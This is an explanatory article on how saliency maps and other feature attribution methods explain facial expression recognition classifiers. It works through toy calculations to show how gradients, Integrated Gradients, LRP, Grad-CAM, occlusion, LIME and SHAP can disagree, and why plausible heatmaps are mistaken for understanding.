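# Saliency maps as explanations of emotion recognition systems, and why they are mistaken for understanding

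## What an emotion classifier does and what it means to explain one

Facial expression recognition (FER) is the task of labelling an image or video of a face with an expression or emotion, such as "anger". It is a branch of affective computing, the study of machines that recognise, simulate or respond to human emotion. Uses of FER include watching drivers for fatigue, estimating pain in newborns, following pupils' attention and measuring reactions to advertisements. Most FER systems today are neural networks, which turn a picture into a label through millions of multiplications that nobody can follow by eye. Researchers therefore often publish the prediction with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the face that contributed to the label. A saliency map drawn in colours is also called a heatmap.

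Facial expression recognition (FER), in the strict sense, means identifying the expression a face shows. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, distinguishes this from inferring what a person feels, or whether the person is depressed or in pain. Those inferences typically require more than a face, such as the voice, the situation or physiological signals. In everyday use, "emotion recognition" covers both, which is one reason heatmaps are mistaken for understanding.

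### From photograph to label

*Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades, 2023) describes a system that recognises facial expressions. Given a photograph of a woman smiling at a birthday party, the system first uses a detector to find her face. A second program places 68 landmarks on the face, computes the centre of each eye from the surrounding landmarks, and rotates the picture so that the two centres are level. The system then crops the picture to the face, which removes most of the party, and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

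Only 13,697 of the 19,044 pictures the researchers selected reached the network, because the detector missed faces that were partly hidden or turned to the side. Any claim about how this network treats faces therefore applies to the 72% of pictures in which the detector found a face.

The network is a version of Inception v3, a large general-purpose image classifier. A smaller network, described in *Understanding How CNNs Recognize Facial Expressions* (del Castillo Torres, Roig-Maimó and colleagues, 2022), works on the same principle and is easier to follow. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that takes a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels. In a convolution, a small grid of weights slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights,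 such as an edge or a curved corner. The network then sets negative sums to zero and, in a step called max-pooling, shrinks the grid of sums by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After three rounds of this, the values depend on combinations of patterns over wide areas of the face. Two final layers combine these values into seven numbers, called class scores, one for each of six emotions and one for neutral.

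Training automatically adjusts the network's weights over many labelled pictures so that the given label gets the highest score. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the network should use.

The last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the party photograph gets 4 for happiness, 2 for surprise, 1 for disgust and 0 for anger, fear and sadness. The probability of happiness is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹ + 3e⁰), or about 0.81, and the system prints "happy". The probabilities of the available labels always add up to one. Manresa-Yee and colleagues trained their network on six emotions with no neutral option, so it labels even a blank face or a yawn as one of the six. Its accuracy averaged about 54% across the six emotions and was highest for happiness, at over 75%.

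CNNs are no longer the default. In the sample that Georgiou and colleagues analysed, 73% of the studies up to 2022 used them, compared with roughly a third of those since. Transformers, which directly relate distant parts of an image to one another, have replaced many of them, and 22% of the studies from 2025 and 2026 use models that combine vision with language. Almost every pipeline still starts with face detection.

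### Where the labels come from

The word "happy" in a classifier's output means whatever it meant in the training data. People posed for the pictures in the older laboratory collections. JAFFE, published in 1997, holds 213 pictures of ten Japanese women making expressions they were asked to make, and its labels record which expression was requested.

Newer collections come from the web, and their labels are strangers' judgements. For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) sent 1,250 queries in six languages, such as "joyful girl" and "furious young lady", to three search engines. The queries were poor labels because the pictures often showed a different emotion. Annotators judged that 4% of the pictures returned by queries for fear showed fear and almost 29% showed happiness. Twelve hired annotators therefore labelled 450,000 images, though the budget covered only one annotator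 for most of them.

To see how far such judgements agree, the researchers had two annotators label the same 36,000 images independently. The two agreed on 60.7% of them. When one annotator chose "happy", the other agreed 79.6% of the time. For fear the figure was 61.1%, and annotators who disagreed most often chose surprise instead. These images became the test set, so each needed a single label. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the emotion in the search query. If neither matched, they picked one of the two at random.

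Georgiou and colleagues list best accuracies of about 68% on AffectNet and suggest that disagreement among annotators, rather than weakness in the models, may set the limit. The annotators' 60.7% agreement rate is only a rough guide to that limit, because they chose among eleven categories, including "none" and "uncertain", on which they agreed very poorly, while the models chose among seven or eight. The real limit is probably somewhat higher. A network that scored perfectly on such data would have learned to reproduce annotators' opinions. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt, and psychologists dispute how much a face reveals about that.

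The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, offers a more neutral way to describe facial expressions. It breaks them down into numbered action units, which are visible muscle movements. Action unit 12 is the lip corner puller and action unit 6 is the cheek raiser. The system describes only movement. A separate set of rules links the units to emotions, and under those rules units 6 and 12 together are a sign of happiness. The distinction will matter for the woman at the party, because her smile involves her cheeks and the skin around her eyes as well as her mouth.

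Action units can also supply labels directly. Del Castillo Torres and colleagues trained their network on 660 pictures of computer-drawn characters. The characters' makers had produced each expression by setting the action units that a drawing manual associates with it. This method removes disagreement between annotators, but it also builds one theory of expression into every label.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a model

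A heatmap of the party photograph is a local explanation because it concerns one output for one input. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023), in *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, give the role of different facial regions in recognising one person's emotion as an example of the first, and the facial movements that most influence an emotion recogniser in general as an example of the second.

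Researchers can combine local explanations into a global one. Manresa-Yee and colleagues computed a map for each test face with LIME, which alters patches of an image and records how the prediction changes. They then warped every face to a standard shape so that their features lined up, and averaged the maps for each expression. The average can mislead, because it may show a pattern that doesn't hold for any single face. For example, if the network relies on the mouth in half the faces and on the eyes in the other half, the average shows a moderate reliance on both.

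LIME is a post-hoc method, which means it explains a model that already exists. Most of the maps in FER are post-hoc feature attributions, which give each part of the input a number for its share in one prediction. The alternative is a model simple enough to understand directly. Johnson and colleagues give two examples, a linear model with few inputs and a small decision tree. They recommend action units as inputs because people can understand a facial movement more easily than a long list of abstract numbers. A linear model might compute its score for "happy" as 0.8 times the strength of the lip corner puller plus 0.5 times the strength of the cheek raiser. This formula shows what would raise the score for any face.

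However, only part of the system is readable. Another neural network usually has to measure the action units first. In the survey by Georgiou and colleagues, the best F1-scores on the two standard benchmarks for this task are about 65% and 63%. An F1-score combines missed detections and false alarms. The transparent formula therefore depends on an opaque and rather error-prone detector. Writing about language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn more generally in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need testing. Their example is attention, the weights some networks use to combine parts of their input. Many researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on the idea.

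### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Suppose the system labels the party photograph "happy" and the heatmap highlights the woman's mouth. This could be a good explanation in three different ways.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A heatmap that highlights the mouth is faithful if the mouth pixels drove the score for "happy". Jacovi and Goldberg treat heatmaps as claims that some parts of the input were more relevant than others. One can test such a claim by erasing parts of the image. Erasing the highlighted region should change the prediction, and erasing the rest should not. They add that a heatmap rests on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently. If a network responds to raised lip corners only when the cheeks are raised too, there is no correct way to divide the credit between mouth and cheeks, so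 any heatmap simplifies what the network computes.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model computes. A map that highlights the mouth on a smiling face is very plausible. But a program could locate the mouth from facial landmarks and paint it red whenever the label is "happy", without consulting the network. Its maps would look just as good but contain no information about the network. Conversely, a faithful map might highlight a balloon at the edge of the crop and look broken to everyone.

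Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of measuring how well people perform with an explanation's help. In their invented example, a system highlights sensible words whenever the model is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

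Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring this an open problem and describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

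Understanding, finally, is a property of the viewer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) attributes the failures of explanations to how well the user grasps the model's reasoning, not to how convincing the explanation is. To make understanding measurable, we define it here as a person's ability to predict what the model will do, including when it will be wrong. One can test this by showing people photographs with labels and heatmaps, then asking them to predict the network's answers on new photographs. The new set has to contain plenty of the network's mistakes. If the network is right nine times out of ten, a person who understands nothing about it can still predict its answers nine times out of ten by ignoring the heatmaps and naming the correct expression.

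### Three claims about a highlighted mouth

A viewer who sees the woman's mouth highlighted may conclude that the mouth mattered, that the model detects smiles, or that the model recognises happiness. People easily move from one conclusion to the next, although each needs more evidence than the one before.

"The mouth mattered" describes one photograph. It is true only if the map is faithful for that prediction, meaning that changing the mouth would have changed the score.

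"The model detects smiles" is a claim about the model in general, and it names a feature, whereas the map only marks a region. The mouth region contains raised lip corners, but also teeth and perhaps an open jaw or lipstick. (When Mollahosseini and colleagues ran software on a sample of AffectNet, it detected lip make-up on 41% of the faces.) Supporting the claim would require testing the model on many faces in which these features vary separately and finding that its score follows the lip corners.

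Published studies sometimes interpret saliency maps without such evidence. Del Castillo Torres and colleagues looked at two correctly labelled pictures of surprise, saw the mouth highlighted, and described the relevant features as parted lips and a dropped jaw. The researchers supplied the description of the muscles themselves, since the map showed only a location. In two pictures of surprise that the network had labelled "fear", the mouth, eyes and brows were highlighted, and the researchers found this coherent too, because the two expressions share those movements. They may well be right about the network, but a reading that fits correct and incorrect answers equally well is weak evidence. The network also failed to identify any of the neutral faces in its test set.

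"The model recognises happiness" is a statement about what the woman felt. A heatmap cannot support it, because neither the pixels nor the annotators' labels record her feelings. Supporting it would require an independent measure of her state, such as her own report, and evidence that the model's output follows that measure even when her face doesn't match her feelings, as in a polite smile. The Hume-Reaction benchmark has roughly this kind of data, since people filmed while reacting to something rated their own reactions. The best test result that Georgiou and colleagues list for it is an average correlation of 0.53 between a model's estimates and those ratings.

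## How a saliency map is computed and drawn

To explain one label for one image, a feature attribution method computes a number for each pixel or patch of pixels, and a drawing program turns the numbers into colours. The cropped face of the woman at the party, at 224 by 224 pixels, needs 50,176 numbers, one per pixel, to account for one score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that without further constraints, infinitely many sets of numbers could account for the score. Different constraints lead to different methods and often different maps.

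The map also depends on the label being explained, so the same photograph has one map for "happy" and another for "surprise". It depends, too, on whether the method explains the class score or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score, because a label's probability can rise just from the scores of other labels falling. Methods that cover up parts of the face usually track the probability, so their map for "happy" may highlight a region whose main effect is to lower the score for "surprise".

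### A small model of surprise

Nobody can check 50,176 numbers by hand, so it helps to begin with an invented model that has only three inputs: brow lowering b, eye widening e and mouth opening m. Its score for surprise is

S = 4em − b

The model multiplies eye widening (e) by mouth opening (m), so each raises the surprise score only when the other is present. A lowered brow (b) reduces the score. A face with b = 1, e = 0.5 and m = 1 scores 4 × 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.

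Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Here the baseline is zero for all three movements and its score is 0, so the methods have one point of score to explain.

### Gradients

The gradient shows how fast the score would change if one input changed very slightly. The attribution of input i is the derivative

Rᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

To compute a saliency map, the software runs the network forward to get the score, then works back through the layers with the chain rule. This backward pass (backpropagation) gives the derivatives of the score with respect to all pixels at once. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The map requires one forward and one backward pass, which take a fraction of a second on current hardware.

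The derivatives of the surprise score are −1 for the brow, 4m = 4 for the eyes and 4e = 2 for the mouth. Widening the eyes by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.04, twice as much as opening the mouth by the same amount. The eyes have the largest derivative because the model multiplies any change in them by the mouth's value, and the mouth is already wide open.

A gradient can be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the entire output. Likewise, if a smile is so broad that a broader one would add nothing to the score for "happy", a gradient map may leave the mouth dark.

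Gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that derivatives can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To smooth the map, they averaged the gradients from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so a smooth map takes up to about 50 times as much computation as a plain one. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. A smoothed map could look clearer because the averaging removed noise or because it removed something the network uses.

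A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The reasoning comes from linear models, where an input's weight times its value is exactly what that input adds to the score. The extra multiplication takes almost no compute. For the surprise face it gives −1, 2 and 2, which add up to 3 although the score is only 1. The total is too high because the method counts the 2 points from the product 4em twice, once for the eyes and once for the mouth.

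### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids both problems by averaging the gradient over a path. For a photograph the usual baseline x′ is a black image, and the path is the same face fading up from black to full brightness. The attribution is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the photograph). It answers the question of how much each pixel contributed to the rise in score between the baseline and the actual image.

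In the surprise example, the three movements grow together from zero. At the point α, mouth opening is α × 1, so the derivative for the eyes is 4α. Its average over the path is 2, and multiplying by e = 0.5 gives 1. For the mouth, the derivative is 4 × 0.5α = 2α, its average is 1, and multiplying by m = 1 gives 1. The brow gets −1. The attributions (−1, 1, 1) now add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the face and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

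A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Each step requires a gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 steps for most networks and up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in score. With 20 steps, their formula gives the eyes and the mouth 1.05 each, so the total for the surprise face is 1.10 instead of 1. With 300 steps, the total is below 1.01.

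Both the straight path and the baseline are choices. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the path by arguing that, among methods of its kind, only theirs satisfies a certain list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Such proofs help only readers who already want those axioms. An impossibility theorem discussed below also limits what completeness can guarantee.

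### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total stays the same at every layer. In their basic rule, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ divides it among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each one contributed:

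Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If a neuron has relevance 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. If the contributions were 3 and −1, it passes back 9 and −3, so the input that lowered the neuron's activation gets negative relevance. The sum in the denominator can come close to zero, so the common ε-rule adds a small number ε to it. Calculating relevance this way takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient.

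Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. Researchers often mix several rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the ε-rule for the final layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. So a reader can't tell from the label "LRP" how a heatmap was computed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU, which is a common case.

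Small details of the rule can change the map. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP attributions. For the inputs 3 and 1, the basic rule above gives 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. The results differ because the networks add the bias, a constant in a neuron's sum, at different places. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the rule's denominator, which gives 3 and −1 for both networks. These attributions add up to 2 instead of the score of 1, because the remaining −1 is assigned to the bias. LRP also has no single answer for the surprise score, because the attributions depend on which network is chosen to compute it.

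Grad-CAM also works backwards but stops early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer. Its output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ a weight, the average gradient of the score over the Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

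It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The map shows roughly where the network detected patterns that raise the score. Computing it takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass.

For surprise, imagine a grid with three cells, for the brow, eyes and mouth, and three feature maps. Each map is active in a different cell, with values of 1, 0.5 and 1 respectively, and only those active cells contribute to the score. Each weight is a third of its map's gradient, which gives −1/3, 4/3 and 2/3. Multiplying the weights by the activity gives −1/3 for the brow and 2/3 each for the eyes and mouth. The last step turns the −1/3 into 0, so the brow disappears from the map.

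Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to locate the object a label names, and they found that keeping these values made localisation worse. Discarding them makes sense for a photograph with a cat and a dog, where negative regions are likely to belong to the other animal. But the lowered brow and the open mouth belong to the same face, so the brow's negative effect on the score is part of the explanation.

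### Covering parts of the face

The remaining methods alter the picture and measure how the classifier's output changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, so they also work on commercial systems that return only a label and a probability.

Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. Later versions usually report the drop, which for a patch P is

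R(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered)

Occlusion measures how much the score drops when one region of the image is covered and the rest is unchanged. Each position of the covering square requires one forward pass, so moving a 32×32-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224×224-pixel face image requires 625 passes.

Setting the brow to zero in the surprise example raises the score from 1 to 2, so its attribution is −1. Removing either the eyes or the mouth lowers the score to −1, a drop of 2. Removing both also lowers it by only 2, because the two are multiplied together and their product is already zero when one is removed. Occlusion tests that combination only if the patch is large enough to cover both. Ancona and colleagues show that patch size changes the map considerably, and in their example only the larger patches highlighted the main subject.

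Another problem is that covering the mouth with a grey square doesn't show how the network would score the same face with its mouth closed. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the network was not trained on such pictures. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator. But a generator given a face with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes might well restore the smile.

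LIME covers many regions at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for images as follows:

1. An algorithm divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and the classifier gives each copy a probability for the chosen label.
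3. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from which superpixels are visible, and limits the formula to a fixed number of them.

The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Each one estimates how much the presence of a patch raises the probability, averaged over partly covered versions of the face. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the number of patches depends on the image and the algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) identifies the default algorithm as Quick-Shift and compares it with others, which lead to different explanations for the same image. If a patch includes both the upper lip and part of the cheek, they share a single attribution.

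*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports that LIME's default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, so LIME tries about one in a trillion of the possible combinations. It is still slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network, the same family as Manresa-Yee and colleagues' face classifier.

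LIME's result for the surprise face depends on the weights in step 3. If all eight combinations of visible and hidden movements count equally, the best linear formula has coefficients of −1, 1 and 1. If only the combinations closest to the full face count, the coefficients approach −1, 2 and 2, the same as for occlusion. Weightings between these extremes give the eyes and the mouth coefficients between 1 and 2. The formula from equal weighting also includes a constant of −0.5, so it wrongly predicts a score of 0.5 for a face whose actual score is 1.

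SHAP removes the freedom to choose these weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature brings:

Rᵢ = Σ over all sets F without i of [ |F|! (M − |F| − 1)! / M! ] × [ S(F and i) − S(F) ]

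M is the number of features, and S(F) is the score when only the features in F are present. Adding the eyes raises the score by 2 points in the half of the orders where the mouth comes first and by 0 in the other half, so the eyes have an average value of 1. The mouth also has a value of 1, by the same reasoning. Adding the brow always lowers the score by 1 point, so its value is −1.

The exact calculation requires the score for every set of features, and 50 superpixels have 2⁵⁰ sets, about a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME, with weights derived from the Shapley formula. These weights make the linear formula match the model's score exactly for the full image and for the image with all features removed. The user chooses the number of samples, and the accuracy depends on that number.

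Computing the map also requires deciding how to represent an absent feature. In SHAP's definition, S(F) is the model's average output over all the values the missing features might take, given those present. Computing this for faces would require knowing which mouths go with which eyes. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest treating the features as independent, which simplifies the calculation but suits faces badly, because the cheeks and mouth move together in a smile.

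### One face, three rankings

The table collects the results for the surprise face. Every entry is a correct calculation on the same model and the same input.

| Method | Brow | Eyes | Mouth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

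When scores are compared by absolute value, the gradient ranks the eyes first, the mouth second and the brow last. Occlusion ranks the eyes and mouth equally, ahead of the brow. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values rank all three equally.

The gradient shows that widening the eyes would make the face look slightly more surprised to this model. Occlusion tests whether the model can manage without seeing the mouth. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the one point of score between the eyes and the mouth. None of these methods reveals that the model multiplies eyes by mouth. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

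Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here only because of the form of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they differ. Applied to a face, it would be a model whose score is the smaller of two values, such as eye widening at 1 and mouth opening at 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the full score of 1 to the eyes, because the eye value is always the smaller one along the path. Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

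### From numbers to colours

A method applied to a colour photograph often returns three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues removed the minus signs and kept the largest of the three. Sundararajan and colleagues combined the three channels and kept the sign. For the surprise face, removing the signs changes the Integrated Gradients result for the brow, eyes and mouth from (−1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1). All three features then appear equally bright, and a viewer would naturally take the lowered brow as evidence for surprise.

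One reason to remove the signs is that they can depend on the background. A pixel's derivative measures how the model's output would change if the pixel became brighter. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one would therefore have gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. They also found unsigned maps clearer on everyday photographs. But Ancona and colleagues left unsigned gradient maps out of their comparison because these cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Losing this distinction is serious for faces, since many expressions differ in whether a movement is present or in its direction, as with raised and lowered brows.

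If the software stores black as zero, multiplying the gradient by the input gives black pixels an attribution of zero, however the network uses them. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball, but whose map can never highlight the ball. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline behaves the same way. On a face, this affects pupils, dark eyebrows and the inside of an open mouth, which are obvious places to look for surprise. For the same reason, equal gradients produce a fainter map on dark skin than on light skin.

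Normalisation then scales the numbers to fit the colour range. Dividing by the largest value turns the gradient result into (−0.25, 1, 0.5) and the occlusion result into (−0.5, 1, 1). Neither picture would change if the model's score were a hundred times smaller, so bright mouths on two faces don't show that the mouth mattered equally in both. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that scaling maps to the range from −1 to 1 also hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients, because the scaled values no longer sum to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline.

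A few pixels usually have far larger values than the others, which would make most of the map almost black if the values were not capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile. In a 224-by-224-pixel image of a face, about 500 pixels then share the brightest colour, however much their original values differ.

Many maps also hide everything below a threshold. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the regions above 15% of the maximum. On the unsigned gradient map for surprise, that threshold would show the brow, the eyes and the mouth, while a threshold of 60% would show only the eyes. LIME pictures have a similar cut-off, because the user decides how many patches to display. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for their photographs, and Manresa-Yee and colleagues used five.

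The colours follow no common convention, so blue on a forehead can mean that it supported the label, opposed it or hardly mattered, depending on the paper. Ancona and colleagues describe red for evidence in favour of the label and blue for evidence against it as usual, and the study of tissue images does the same. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) reverses the two. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive and red for negative values on an image of a retina, then red for positive and blue for negative in a text example one page later. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the important regions in the Grad-CAM panels and blue marks them in the occlusion panels. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, use red for high values and blue for low ones, so a blue forehead in their maps is mostly unimportant.

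Grad-CAM maps must also be enlarged to the size of the photograph, because their grid is so coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel face. Where the last layer is a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide and the map has only 49 values for the entire face. A single cell can then cover a corner of the mouth and part of the cheek. As the software enlarges the grid, it blends neighbouring cells into one another. This blending produces the smooth edges on the map, so they don't show where the network's evidence begins or ends.

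Such blobs are less useful on faces than on ordinary photographs. In a street scene, a blob can show that the network responded to the bus and not the tree, but a face classifier receives a crop that contains little except a face. John and colleagues compared eight kinds of map on a face recognition network and found that Grad-CAM and two related methods mostly highlighted the middle of the face. They found occlusion maps the most informative, though this too was a judgement by eye.

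### Averaging maps on a standard face

Before averaging the maps of many faces, FER researchers warp each map onto a standard face. Faces differ in shape and head angle, so without this step one person's mouth would be averaged with another's chin.

Manresa-Yee and colleagues use the 68 landmarks that their system has already placed on each face. They add 17 points along the top of the head and one at each corner of the picture, then connect the 89 points into a mesh of triangles. The standard face has the same mesh with its own proportions. For each pixel of the standard face, the program finds the triangle that contains it and calculates its position as a weighted average of the three corners, for example 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of the third. Applying the same weights to the corresponding corners in the photograph gives the matching point, and the program copies the map's value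 from there.

The meaning of an averaged heatmap depends on the maps that go into it. Manresa-Yee and colleagues configured LIME to mark the five most important patches of each face. In an average of these masks, a bright mouth shows that the mouth was often among the five, but not how strongly it affected the score. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same three steps of explaining, warping and averaging but replaces LIME with gradient maps, mainly because they take less computation. LIME typically needs more than 1,000 passes through the network for each image, while a gradient map needs one. The paper also cites evidence that gradient maps are more faithful. Its averages show how sensitive the score is to small changes in each region, rather than how often the region was among the top five, so a difference between the two studies' heatmaps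 could come from the method as easily as from the networks.

The sign also matters when maps are averaged. If a visible brow raises the score by one point in half of the photographs and lowers it by one point in the other half, the signed maps average to zero and the brow looks irrelevant, while the unsigned maps average to one and the brow looks important in all of them. Normalising each map before averaging also affects the result, because a face on which the network barely responded then counts as much as one on which it responded strongly.

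John and colleagues use a three-dimensional face model instead of flat triangles. They fit the model to the photograph and place a small patch over each of the model's points in turn. For each patch, they record the drop in the classifier's confidence at the matching place on a neutral frontal face. Seen from the front, the points crowd together at the sides of the face, where the surface curves away, and are sparse on the nose. Adding up the drops would make the sides too bright, so John and colleagues divide each pixel's total by the number of times a patch covered it. Without this correction, the nose stayed dark in their example, although the network relied on it.

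In their experiments the pattern was already clear after 100 random images and hardly changed after 1,000, so the average can be estimated well from relatively few images. However, the standard face's own expression affects the result. A neutral face normally has a closed mouth, which leaves hardly any room for the inside of an open one, so a network that recognises surprise by the dark gap between the lips would appear, on the standard face, to be using the lips.

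## How heatmaps became the usual explanation for emotion classifiers

Most research that explains emotion classifiers shows which inputs mattered most, usually with a heatmap when the input is a face. In the most detailed count of this research, Johnson and colleagues searched three databases in November 2022 for studies that recognise emotions or related states from audio or visual data. They found 273 articles, read 65 in full, and kept the 29 that treated interpretability as a contribution. They set no start date, but all 29 appeared between 2018 and 2022.

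| Kind of explanation | Papers | Of these, shown as a picture or chart of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution on a finished model | 13 | 13 |
| Other methods on a finished model | 2 | 0 |
| Model with attention weights | 5 | 5 |
| Transparent model, such as a small decision tree | 3 | 2 |
| Other model built to be interpretable | 6 | 1 |

Of the 15 papers that explained a finished model, 13 used feature attribution. Nine of those applied it to raw images, where the natural result is a saliency map. The other four applied it to measurements, such as facial geometry or voice properties, whose scores are better suited to a bar chart.

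The remaining 14 of the 29 papers built models meant to be interpretable from the start. Eight of these also presented their results as pictures or charts of importance, bringing the number of papers that did so to 21. The exceptions include a model that learned rules about action units and printed them as text, and one that reconstructed each face from the network's compressed version of it.

Few of the researchers checked whether their explanations worked. Four of the 29 papers involved users in the evaluation, and one tested the validity of its explanations quantitatively without users. In more than half, the researchers evaluated their explanations only by looking at a handful of examples, or in one case a single example. Johnson and colleagues conclude that researchers took the interpretability of their methods for granted.

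Newer reviews reach similar conclusions but give fewer numbers. *Explainable AI for Audio and Visual Affective Computing* (Johnson, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,190 articles, included 65, and again found only a limited set of methods. The two samples come from the same group and probably overlap, so they can't be added together. *A systematic review of vision transformer and explainable AI advances* (Kus, Koçak and Keles, 2026) covered research from 2021 to 2025 that combines facial expressions with other signals, and reported limited progress in explainability.

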